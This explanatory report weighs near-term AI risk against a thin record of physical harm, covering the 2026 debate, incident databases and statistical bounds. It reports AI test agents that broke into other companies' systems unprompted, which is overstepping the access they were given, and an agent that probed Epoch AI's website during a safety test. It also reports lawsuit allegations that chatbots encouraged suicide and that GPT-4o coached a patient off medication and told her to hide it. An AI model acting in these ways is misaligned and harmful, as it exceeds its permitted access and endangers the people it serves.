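# Judging near-term AI risk from a thin record of physical harm

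## What the dispute is about

Near-term risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the chance that AI systems that exist now, or that companies are already developing, will cause serious harm within about three years. Most of the argument about it concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models began as tools that answer questions in text. Their makers now also run them as agents, which work towards a goal through a long series of actions on computers and networks, often with nobody checking each step.

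People ordinarily judge how dangerous something is by counting the harm it has done. For AI that count looks small, at least for direct physical harm, which means death, injury or material damage that an AI system's output or action helped cause. Examples of such outputs and actions include a driverless car's steering decision and advice that a person then followed. The same systems also do much ordinary work badly. Some people conclude that nobody can yet assess the danger realistically. Others answer that past harm is the wrong evidence to use, or that the record is worse than it seems.

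This report calls people who put the probability of severe AI harm low *the sceptics*, and people who put it high *the concerned*. Views vary within each group. Several sceptics believe that AI already does great harm, but of a different kind from the harm the warnings describe, and several of the concerned think that today's models are fairly safe.

### The two arguments

Sceptics rarely set out their case in steps, but a strong version would run as follows.

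1. Present AI systems have done little direct physical harm, although very many people use them.
2. They fail often, including at tasks that a competent person finds easy.
3. The capabilities that a system would need in order to do severe physical harm are hypothetical. Nobody has observed a system that has them.
4. An estimate of danger is only as good as the observed harm or demonstrated capability behind it.
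5. So estimates of severe near-term danger rest on speculation.

Sceptics usually leave the fourth step unstated, but their conclusion depends on it because the first three steps describe AI systems, while the conclusion is about estimates.

In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues gave one of the fuller arguments that AI lacks the capabilities to cause human extinction. They were responding to a May 2023 statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, so their examples predate today's agents. They granted that AI already beat people at many tasks, but found it easily fooled, prone to stating falsehoods and unreliable at causal inference. Most of the essay concerns the missing capabilities. They argued that one species drives another to extinction by competing with it for resources, hunting it, or altering its climate or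 habitat, and that AI at the time did none of these. AI also depends on people for electricity, chips and networks. In their view, to get rid of people it would first need an economy in which mining, shipping, power generation and chip-making ran without them, and it could not kill on a large scale without controlling weapons of mass destruction. They thought each step towards such a world would give people a chance to intervene.

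They also answered the argument that the stakes are too high to wait for evidence. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, they argued, then any probability above zero makes the expected loss infinite, and extinction outranks every other problem however weak the case that it will happen. They compared this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that one should believe in God because hell would be infinitely bad.

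In *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, Salvaggio (2025) argues that AI systems are dangerous because they are weak. He thinks much of their apparent progress is interface design and smoother wording, which lead users to trust a system more without making it reason any better. He calls the systems "extremely brittle" and considers misplaced faith in them the greatest risk that AI poses.

The opposing argument starts from a different place.

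1. A system can do harm when it is capable of a harmful act and has access to the means: networks, money, laboratories, machines, or people who will act on its output.
2. Capability and access are both rising.
3. The systems of the next three years will therefore be stronger and better connected than the systems that produced the record so far.
4. The behaviour of weaker systems is a poor guide to what stronger ones will do.
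5. So a thin record of harm gives little ground for a low estimate of near-term danger.

People concerned about AI risk often defend the claim about weaker systems by citing the history of OpenAI's GPT models. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander recalls that GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not correctly answer how many trophies are on a table after someone puts down two and then adds another. Critics took such failures as signs of a lasting limit, but GPT-4 then answered the question easily. Alexander also cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single general factor accounts for about 80% of the variance in models' scores on any given test. This suggests to him that models improve at all kinds of tasks together. He accepts that progress will eventually level off, but he denies that anyone has a good argument for placing the ceiling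 just above the current models or just below human ability.

The newest claims about AI capability are large. In late November 2026, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, credited Claude and Levent Alpoge with a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. A weekly blog is thin support for such a claim, but the claim illustrates what people concerned about AI mean when they say that capability is rising. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* framed the worry about access as a question of what could happen once this technology can reach robots as well as websites.

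Sceptics conclude that the risk estimates are poorly supported, and the concerned conclude that a thin record of harm offers little comfort. A person could accept both arguments, and would then have to treat high and low estimates alike as guesses. That would leave the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting early on weak evidence and waiting for strong evidence that may come too late.

### The exchange of autumn 2026

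The dispute reached the general public in September 2026. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and other AI companies then disclosed break-ins by their own agents. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and explained why in a thread on X, which Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes at length. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the ...". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on alignment (getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend), publicly agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%.

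Coxon gave his reasons in a radio interview, transcribed in WYSO's *Former Anthropic researcher outlines threat of AI going rogue* (2026). He said that AI capabilities were accelerating, that nobody yet knew how to control such systems safely, and that nobody knew whether researchers would solve that problem in time if the companies kept racing. He called the July break-in "concrete proof" that an AI system can decide for itself to go rogue, because nobody had instructed the agents to hack anything.

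Futrelle (2026) centred his case on the same incidents in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, an article in The Nation. He thought the summer's disclosures implied that there were more incidents, just as seeing one cockroach in the kitchen implies that there are others. By mid-September the disclosures involved OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and independent researchers were alleging further break-ins that OpenAI had not confirmed.

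The sceptics who answered had quite different complaints. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) treated Coxon as a reliable source on what people inside the companies believe, but doubted that technical staff know much about how the world works outside their field. He also argued that even if machines want to take over, are superintelligent and cannot be unplugged, someone still has to explain how this would kill every human. He had never seen anyone who worries about this explain it carefully.

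In *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (Prospect, 7 October), the science writer Philip Ball objected to how the press had handled the story. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had published the same warning in 2014, and others had repeated it for years. Ball found almost no one in the coverage asking where the claims came from, because journalists assumed that the people who make a technology know best. He wrote that the real counter-argument concerns the framing and has little to do with numbers or probabilities. *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026) had already argued that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators and that most of their predictions have been wrong.

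The technology critic Paris Marx raises a harsher suspicion in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, that the warnings serve the AI companies' profits. The newsletter *Big Technology* rejected this, arguing that the warnings would be a massive failure as marketing because talk of extinction had brought calls for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed fast growth to justify their valuations.

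Other sceptics see people as the greater danger. In *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, the journalist Carl Franzen (2026) reasoned that an AI powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value it, and that humans using AI to hurt other humans are the likelier threat. He is therefore sceptical only about the danger from rogue AI. If someone builds a weapon with an AI system's help and it kills people, the deaths count as direct physical harm from AI because the system's output helped cause them. Franzen also reported a Blue Rose Research poll of about 2,300 people, in which 64% thought it very or somewhat likely that advanced AI would eventually threaten humanity's survival. Critics have accused the firm, which is aligned with the Democratic Party, of asking leading questions in its AI polls.

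The dispute was still going in late November, when the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) wrote in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* that Alexander had challenged him to a public debate for money. Pinker declined because he considers competitive debates a poor way to seek the truth. He criticises the kind of story told in *AI 2027*, a forecast of April 2025 that Alexander co-wrote. In one of its endings, a superintelligent system appears safe, brings the world prosperity, and then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Pinker notes that Alexander has put the chance of extinction by AI at between one in five and one in three, without giving dates. In the same month, TVW, a public-affairs broadcaster in Washington State, featured opposing views from Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Scher expects catastrophe if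 anyone builds superintelligence with current methods, while LeCun fears centralised control of AI far more than a machine takeover.

### Three questions in one

People in this exchange tend to answer three questions together: whether current systems are dangerous, whether the systems of the next three years will be, and whether anyone can know.

Coxon distinguishes the current risk from the risk over the next few years. "Right now there's no risk of extinction," he told CNN, according to IBTimes Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*. He said the worst that current models could do was hack into something and perhaps cause a lot of damage to infrastructure. He was far more alarmed about the next few years, and told the Wall Street Journal that things could be out of control by the end of 2027. His argument requires little certainty about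 the outcome. He said in the WYSO transcript that even a tiny chance of such a system going rogue matters, because it would be able to dominate humanity.

Hubinger also called the risk from present models low. He fears superintelligence that arises from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. His figure covers ten years, so someone could agree with it and still expect nothing terrible in the next three.

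Marcus sees more present harm than either of them. He thinks AI is already hurting people, but he does not expect machines to attempt a takeover any time soon. The sceptics themselves disagree about whether anyone can know the risk. Richards and colleagues thought that people can and should forecast AI's near future, but that the unknowns grow too fast for plans about the distant future to be useful. Big Technology called the risk of extinction "completely unquantifiable" and said that a percentage only makes guesswork look like mathematics, but it advised against dismissing the fears. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refuses to give a number because he thinks the risk depends partly on what people decide to do. In IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, he says that the chance of disaster is very low if companies and governments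 choose well, and could be higher than Hubinger's figure if they choose badly.

The severity of the harm under discussion also shifts. Nearly all the figures in the exchange are for human extinction, but much physical harm falls short of that. IT之家's *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a Chinese news report on the letter in which Pinker declined to debate, lists the risks he does take seriously: bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper constraints. Any of these could kill people within three years. He also admits there that he underestimated how capable language models would become.

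### What "dangerous" covers

The word "dangerous" has several meanings, which an example will help to separate. In this example, a large dog lives behind a garden fence, and a postman calls at the house 300 times a year.

A *hazard* is a condition or event that could plausibly lead to harm but has not done so. The low fence is a hazard. If the dog gets over it and runs at the postman, but he reaches his van in time, that is a *near miss*, an event in which some of the steps towards a harm occurred but the harm did not. *Exposure* is the amount of use over which one counts harms, whether in miles, users or years. Here it is the 300 calls.

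*Capability* is what the dog can do at its best. On dry ground and with a good run-up, it can clear the fence. *Reliability* is how consistently it does so across repeated and varied attempts, which may be only one jump in fifty. *Propensity* is how often it does a harmful thing that it is able to do. When this dog escapes, it usually barks or wanders off, but on one escape in sixty it bites the postman.

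*Risk* is the probability of a harm taken together with its severity, over a stated period. If the dog jumps at the fence on every call, the expected number of bites in a year is

300 × 1/50 × 1/60 = 0.1,

or roughly one chance in ten of a bite. That still leaves out severity. A bigger dog with the same habits would bite no more often, and the postman would have more to fear from it.

These distinctions explain some of the ways the two sides talk past each other. Sceptics who say that AI systems often fail are talking about reliability. The concerned are talking about capability when they list what the newest models have achieved, and Coxon's point about agents that hacked a company without being told to is about propensity. The Hugging Face break-in injured nobody, and people disagree about what to call it. Futrelle treats it like a near miss, as a sign of worse to come. TechCentral.ie's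 *AI doom threats obscure the reality of our hacky computer systems* describes a program imitating hacker games against weak security, and treats the break-in as evidence of a hazard that people had made. Even the sceptics' opening premise, that AI has done little physical harm, depends on a count of injuries and on the exposure behind it, and both figures are hard to obtain.

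## Checking the record of deaths and injuries

AI has done some direct physical harm. In March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she wheeled her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The claim that AI has done little such harm is harder to check than the claim that it has done none, because the answer depends on what counts as AI and how close the link between a system and an injury must be.

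An AI system can play several roles in a death. It may steer the machine that hits someone or give advice that a person follows. An army may use it to choose targets, and an attacker may use it to prepare. The quality of the evidence varies widely between these roles and is best for machines steered by AI.

### Machines that move

Investigators from the US National Transportation Safety Board could reconstruct the Tempe crash from the car's data. The software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly. The safety driver, who was supposed to take over in such a situation, was looking at her phone. The board named the driver's inattention as the probable cause and also criticised Uber's safety procedures. The software was one of several factors in the death, but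 its part is clear.

The Cruise case of October 2023 also had both human and software causes. A human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too and stopped. Its software then started to pull the taxi over while she was underneath, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

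Driver-assistance systems, which steer and brake while a human stays responsible, have a longer but less clear record. The US road-safety regulator closed its investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in April 2024 after finding at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system apparently played a part. It is hard to tell how much of the blame for such crashes belongs to the driver and how much to a design that let the driver look away.

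*AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 records added to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported cases, between May and July 2026. They include a driverless taxi striking two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China; an injury to a San Francisco cyclist, to which two Waymo robotaxis allegedly contributed; and a fatal crash at a Texas home, in which the Tesla driver reportedly said that driver assistance was on.

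Robotaxis are also a rare case with a good measure of exposure, because the companies log their miles. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities and reported 85% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries. The company has an interest in that result, and the percentage is based on very few crashes because serious ones are so rare. The comparison is still a much better kind of evidence than a list of accidents.

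The cars in Tempe and San Francisco did not run on language models, however, and most of the current dispute is about language models. Someone who says AI has hurt nobody is wrong about the cars, but may have been referring only to chatbots.

### Advice to a user

A chatbot cannot physically touch anyone, so in these cases any harm from its output comes through a person's own decision. Most of the public evidence comes from lawsuits, in which each side presents the account that helps its case.

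The earliest suits concerned Character.AI, a platform where users role-play with bots modelled on fictional characters. The Nation's *A Landmark Suit Against Meta and YouTube Opens the Floodgate* recounts two of them. Juliana Peralta, 13, from Colorado, took her own life in 2023, and Sewell Setzer, 14, from Florida, took his in 2024. Both had become deeply involved with the platform's bots. Peralta's mother said the bots responded to her daughter's talk of suicide with something like a pep talk. According to The Nation, Character.AI and its partner Google settled both suits without admitting liability, but Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta’s Big Court Defeat Has Huge Implications for Lawsuits*, counted only one Character.AI settlement at about the same time. A settlement does not establish whether the bots caused the deaths.

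OpenAI is contesting a lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025. His parents allege that ChatGPT was a defective product and encouraged him to end his life. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company denies ChatGPT caused his death and says he broke its terms of service. OpenAI also claims he told the chatbot that he had had suicidal thoughts since the age of 11 and that people had ignored his cries for help. The family's lawyer called this response "disturbing". The chat logs in OpenAI's filing are under seal, so outsiders cannot judge between the two accounts.

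In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with epilepsy, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reported their allegation that, before she died, GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, helped her stop taking her seizure medicine and told her to hide this from her doctors. No court had tested the allegation at the time. If the chat logs support it, causation may be easier to establish here than in the suicides, because doctors know much about what happens when a patient stops such a medicine.

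The number of suits is growing. Harrison Dupré counted more than a dozen death and harm suits against OpenAI in March 2026, and on 16 October the plaintiffs' lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three more, including one over the death of a 15-year-old. Lawsuits are allegations, though, and publicity about earlier suits probably encourages later ones.

Professionals also take advice from AI. One record in Atherton's list concerns a surgical navigation system that allegedly contributed to a patient's stroke during a sinus operation in 2023.

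### Selection of military targets

If AI has helped to kill people in large numbers, it has done so in war, as Matthew Petti argued in the American magazine Reason in September 2026. He described a new documentary, *NAZA*, in which Israeli intelligence officers testify that they used AI to surveil and kill Palestinians in Gaza, including civilians. The Israeli military denies the allegations. Petti also reported that the United States used an AI system to select over 1,000 targets for its opening attack on Iran, and that Russia and Ukraine are deploying drones that choose their own targets when they lose contact with their pilots.

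The causal evidence is poor because armies keep it secret. The opening attack on Iran included the bombing of an elementary school in Minab, which killed 150 people. Some journalists at first suspected that AI had picked the school as a target. Petti writes that leaks from the military's investigation instead suggest human negligence played a major role. A month earlier, Atherton's list still gave the strike a title that described an AI-enabled targeting system as "reportedly implicated". The two accounts could both be true, since officials can be negligent about a target that software proposed, but no public evidence shows that this happened.

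These deaths fit neither side of the public argument very well. Petti attributes the danger to what governments want to do, rather than to the nature of AI. The deaths still count as direct physical harm, as defined here, whenever a system's output put a person or a building on the list. A sceptic who counts only accidents and rogue machines leaves out what may be the largest part of the record.

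### Help to an attacker

The AI Incident Database also contains several cases in which someone allegedly consulted ChatGPT before attacking people. Atherton's list includes the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025 and a school stabbing that injured three pupils in Pirkkala, Finland, a month later. Both attackers allegedly used the chatbot in their planning.

Evidence that an attacker used a chatbot does not show that it helped him. He may have asked questions that any search engine would have answered, then done what he would have done anyway. Showing that the chatbot contributed requires knowing what information he got from it, whether he relied on it, and what he would otherwise have tried.

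The table sets out the main cases by role.

| System | Harm | Role | Strength of the causal evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber test car, Tempe, 2018 | One pedestrian died | Machine that moves | Strong: federal investigators had the car's data, and found human causes too |
| Cruise robotaxi, San Francisco, 2023 | One pedestrian seriously injured | Machine that moves | Strong for the dragging; a human driver caused the first impact |
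| Tesla Autopilot, to 2024 | At least 13 fatal crashes | Machine that moves, under a driver's supervision | Moderate: the regulator found an apparent role for driver misuse |
| Character.AI bots, 2023 and 2024 | Two teenagers died by suicide | Advice to a user | Untested: settlements without admission of liability |
| ChatGPT, 2025 (Raine) | One teenager died by suicide | Advice to a user | Contested: the family alleges causation and OpenAI denies it |
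| GPT-4o (Wan) | One woman with epilepsy died | Advice to a user | Allegation in a suit of October 2026 |
| Israeli targeting software, Gaza | Deaths of Palestinians, including civilians | Selection of military targets | Officers' testimony, which the military denies |
| US targeting software, Minab, 2026 | 150 people died | Selection of military targets | Weak: leaks point to human negligence |
| ChatGPT, Florida State University, 2025 | A mass shooting | Help to an attacker | Allegation of use in planning |
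| ChatGPT, Pirkkala, 2025 | Three pupils injured | Help to an attacker | Reported use in planning; its effect is unclear |

### How the databases collect and grade cases

People use databases to judge how common such harm is, because individual cases cannot show it. The three databases they cite most work quite differently from one another.

People submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and editors merge reports of the same event into one numbered incident. The database indexes "harms or near harms" from deployed AI systems, so some entries record no injury. One of the newest in November 2026 concerned a self-driving bus in Toyooka, Japan, that scraped a stone wall and hurt nobody.

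Human graders have applied a stricter test to part of the collection. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, requires an entity that suffered harm and a direct link between that harm and an AI system's behaviour. Two annotators classify each incident independently. In the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1 Charts*, 21 of 28 graded incidents in transport and storage met the definition of AI harm, but only 7 of 15 in health and social work did.

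The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to grade incidents. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) explains that the model first summarises the reports on an incident and identifies the harms. In a separate pass, it rates the severity of each type of harm, including physical harm, using only that structured summary, because commentary in the original reports had led to misclassifications. Spot-checks by Mylius, who created the tracker, suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's. Errors were more common for harms that require a qualitative judgement than for harms that can be counted, such as deaths.

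MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a small pilot that compared machine with human grading more carefully. Two experts independently rated ten types of harm in each of ten incidents, then settled their differences. The tracker's team compared eight language models' ratings with the settled ones. For severity it used quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises a two-point disagreement four times as heavily as a one-point one.

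The two experts' agreement score on harm severity was only 0.31. Several models agreed with the settled ratings at least that well, but 0.31 is a low bar. After the team revised the instructions, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the human level on all five classification schemes, but this test used the same ten incidents the team had used for the revision. The pilot gives some reason to think that a model grades about as consistently as a person, but much less reason to trust either to judge how badly people were hurt.

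The third database, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and is almost entirely automated. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups them into events. Language models then sort about 1,000 AI-related events a day into incidents, hazards and unrelated stories. The OECD does not independently verify what the articles say. Its definition of an incident is also far broader than physical harm and includes breaches of intellectual property rights.

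### How many cases, and how many of them physical

These differences produce very different totals. The highest incident number in the AI Incident Database had reached 1,828 by mid-November 2026, which is only a rough guide to the number of entries. According to the front page of its tracker, *How is AI harming us?*, the MIT AI Risk Initiative has classified 1,600 of them. In mid-September the OECD monitor showed about 17,600 incidents and hazards combined, while a listing on the OECD site with an entry two days newer showed about 17,000. One of those entries was a warning about AI from China's minister of state security, which is news but not really an incident.

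In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) screened the OECD reports for whether harm had occurred and whether an AI system had contributed, then combined them with two other databases and merged the duplicates. They ended with 9,001 incidents between January 2016 and early September 2026. Of these, 6,129 came from the OECD monitor, about a third of what it displayed. That total of 9,001 is probably the best available count of reported AI harm of every kind, most of which is not physical.

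The share of incidents involving physical harm is known much less well. Paligo, a Swedish software company, put harm to physical safety at 20% of incidents in *The Anatomy of Harmful AI*. According to PPC Land's *Most AI harm comes from software, not robots, 1,400 incidents show* (2026), Paligo took 1,406 incidents from the AI Incident Database and searched for keywords where human gradings were missing. A vendor's keyword count is weak evidence, and threats to safety include more than injuries. As a rough check, at least a dozen of the 148 titles in Atherton's list, or 8%, report or allege a death or bodily injury. Atherton warns against reading such groups as rates, because they partly reflect what he chose to research that quarter.

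The mix of entries has also shifted away from physical machines. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Incident timeline* attributes around half of reported incidents to systems that generate video, voices or images. The share of incidents involving physical harm could therefore fall simply because reports of deepfakes are growing faster than reports of crashes.

### Why the counts mislead

All three databases depend on what journalists find worth reporting. Atherton, who edits the AI Incident Database, told Booth (2026) in *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* that published reports cover a fraction of the harm people experience, and that rising counts partly reflect closer media scrutiny. OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* found that reported incidents were increasing while their rate per AI-related news event stayed stable. This could mean that the press is writing more about AI and the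 danger per story has not changed. Other explanations are possible, because the amount of AI news is a poor measure of how much AI is used.

Selection also distorts which harms appear. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 reported incidents involving children, notes that the method favours acute, alarming events with a legal trail. A suicide that leads to a lawsuit is recorded, but a patient who follows bad medical advice and quietly gets worse probably is not. This suggests that the databases undercount injuries more than deaths, and harm from chatbots more than harm from robotaxis, because a car crash leaves a police report.

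A better record would take investigations like those in aviation. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out that specialist teams investigate air accidents at length and publish their findings. Nobody does this for chatbots. Allmendinger and colleagues found that AI companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents that could be matched with their filings to the US securities regulator. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public.

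The missing exposure figures are as serious a problem as the missing cases. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, worked through an example. They asked in how many conversations about suicide or self-harm chatbots had encouraged US users, or failed to discourage them. OpenAI has said that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. The researchers applied that share to everyone in the United States who used a chatbot, a number that they put at about 243 million a week by December 2025. That gives

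243,000,000 × 0.0015 ≈ 365,000 people in a week.

They estimated that there were 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Using OpenAI's published test results, they estimated that chatbots responded badly in 2.4 million of the 2024 conversations and 4 million of the 2025 ones. The number of bad responses rose by two-thirds, while the rate fell from 60% to 33%. On these figures, each conversation was becoming safer, but someone who looked only at the totals would conclude that chatbots were becoming more dangerous.

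The figures are rough. The test results came from conversations that OpenAI had picked as challenging, so the true rate of bad responses in ordinary ones may well be lower, and other companies' chatbots may behave differently. In Mengesha and colleagues' model, the probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell was only 59%. A bad response also does not necessarily cause an injury. When Mengesha and colleagues removed duplicates and composite stories from the OECD monitor's US cases for 2025, three cases remained, with four people harmed. Nobody knows where the true number of injuries falls between those four people and the 4 million conversations.

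Even a complete list of deaths would not show how many AI caused. ChatGPT had about 850 million weekly users in December 2025. If 0.15% of them showed signs of suicidal planning, that is nearly 1.3 million people a week, and some of them would die by suicide after a conversation even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. To find the extra deaths, researchers would have to compare users with similar people who did not use a chatbot. They would also have to subtract the people a conversation kept alive, who never appear in an incident database.

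OpenAI's point about Raine's earlier history is a version of this argument, but the argument is weaker when applied to a single case than to statistics. A person who was already at risk can still die because of what someone, or something, told him. A court decides whether the product contributed to Raine's death, and under the definition used here a contribution is enough. Whether AI raises the number of deaths overall is a separate question, and the answer could be no even if every family in these suits is right.

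The same distinction applies to self-driving cars and military targeting. A robotaxi that kills one person may replace human drivers who would have killed several. An army that selects targets with software might have bombed the same buildings without it, or fewer because its analysts could not have chosen targets as quickly.

### Which versions of the premise survive

A sceptic can still defend several narrower claims, provided the qualifications stay in.

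One claim is that no mass-casualty event outside war has an AI system as an established cause. The claim excludes war because of Gaza, where there is serious testimony about AI's role and a firm denial. The word "established" is needed because of cases like one on Atherton's list, a report that Google's earthquake alerts for Android phones underestimated the Turkish earthquake of February 2023 and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people. That earthquake killed tens of thousands. The alert system did not cause it, and nobody can say how many people would have escaped with a few more seconds' notice, but someone who counts failed warnings as harm might reject the claim altogether.

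Any part language models have played in a death is still only alleged or inferred, whereas investigators have established what the self-driving cars in Tempe and San Francisco did. Reporting on the chatbot lawsuits describes denials and settlements but no verdict that a chatbot caused a death, though a single trial could change that.

The most important claim for the argument about rogue AI is that no documented death has resulted from a language-model agent's own unprompted action. The cases described here, which run to mid-November 2026, contain no counterexample. No injuries were reported from the agents that broke into computer systems during the year, or from those in the database's latest such entry, which tried to exploit the website of the research organisation Epoch AI during a safety test. Drones that pick their own targets don't count as counterexamples, because people launched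 them in order to kill. The claim is only as reliable as the reporting behind it. If an agent's intrusion slowed down a hospital's computers and a patient died as a result, journalists would probably call it a cyberattack, and the agent's involvement might never become public.

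## Working out what a clean record proves

Sceptics can still say that no AI system is an established cause of any mass-casualty event outside war. How much we can infer from this about the next three years depends on the length of the record, how much harm people expected by now, and how closely future systems will resemble past ones. The length is the easiest to account for because it requires only arithmetic.

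### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same unknown probability *p* in each of *n* independent trials. The chance that it never happens is

(1 − p)ⁿ.

Someone who has seen no events can ask how large *p* could be before such a record became surprising. By convention, a result is surprising if it would turn up less than 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

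n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When *p* is small, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

By the rule of three, after *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper bound on the probability per trial is about 3/*n*. If the probability were higher than that, the chance of a clean record would be less than about 5%. The true probability may be far below the bound, so 3/*n* is not an estimate of it.

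Such a bound can be weak, as the example of the postman and the dog shows. If the postman makes his 300 calls in a year without a bite, the rule gives an upper bound of 3/300, or 1% per call, which is three bites a year. His clean year is compatible with that rate and with the example's true rate of one bite in ten years.

Driverless cars have the same problem on a larger scale. In 2016 two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, asked how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers do. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, took the human rate as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. They used the exact version of the rule,

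n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R),

where C is the confidence level and R is the probability of getting through a mile without a death. At 95% confidence the answer is 275 million miles, and the rule of three gives the same figure:

3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million.

A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover the required 275 million miles without a death. A single death during the test would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

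Kalra and Paddock regarded 275 million miles as a lower limit, because real cars will sometimes kill people. It would take more than 11 billion miles to show, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference, that cars with a fatality rate 20% below the human one are safer. The same fleet would need 518 years to drive that far. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match the human injury rate. Rarer harms take more exposure to rule out, and the harms people fear most from AI are very rare or have never happened.

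### Four years of chatbots

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, so the public has had chatbots of this kind for four years. If each year counts as one trial, the upper bound is

3/4 = 0.75 mass-casualty events a year.

With so few trials, the figure is better treated as a rate than as a probability. That rate corresponds to about a 53% chance of at least one such event in any given year. Hardly anyone in the dispute believes today's chatbots are that dangerous, so the record rules out almost no one's view. Lowering the bound to 1% a year would take 300 years without such an event.

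A sceptic may object that years are the wrong unit. People have held many billions of conversations with chatbots. If each conversation is a trial, the bound per conversation is tiny. But next year will bring billions more conversations, and the yearly figure has to include them all. The unit therefore cancels out. Whatever one counts, the upper bound on the expected number of events is

3 × (future exposure / past exposure).

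If next year brings half as much use as the past four years combined, the bound for next year is 1.5 events. This is higher than the 0.75 that constant use would give, because use has grown.

Most of those conversations are also poor tests of the danger. We can learn very little from a billion homework requests about what would happen if a competent person tried to build a weapon with a chatbot's help. The relevant number is how many serious attempts there have been, which nobody knows. If there have been only a few, the clean record is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks.

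### How far the record should move an opinion

Bayesian reasoning takes into account what people already believed, which an upper bound leaves out. A person multiplies their starting odds between two hypotheses by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under the other.

Suppose the sceptic holds that systems already in public use had practically no chance of causing a mass-casualty event. A clean record then has a probability of about 1. The concerned person gave those systems a 5% chance each year. On that view, the probability of four clean years is

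0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81.

The likelihood ratio is 1/0.81, or about 1.23 in the sceptic's favour. An observer who began with even odds should now put them at about 55:45. At this pace, the observer would need 57 clean years to reach 95% confidence in the sceptic's hypothesis.

The result depends heavily on what the concerned person expected from systems already in use.

| What the concerned person expected | Probability of four clean years | Even odds become |
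|---|---|---|
| 1% chance each year | 0.96 | 51:49 for the sceptic |
| 5% chance each year | 0.81 | 55:45 |
| 20% chance each year | 0.41 | 71:29 |
| 50% chance each year | 0.06 | 94:6 |
| 1%, 2%, 4%, then 8% | 0.86 | 54:46 |
| Harm only from later systems | 1 | 50:50, no change |

The row with a rising chance is closer to what many concerned people believe than the rows with a constant one. In that row, the chance of a catastrophe doubles each year and reaches 16% in the fifth. An observer who began with even odds on this view would put the chance of a catastrophe at 0.5% in the first year. By the fifth year, the observer would still give the view a weight of 46%, and so would put that year's chance at about 7%. A person can therefore update correctly on every clean year and still become more worried.

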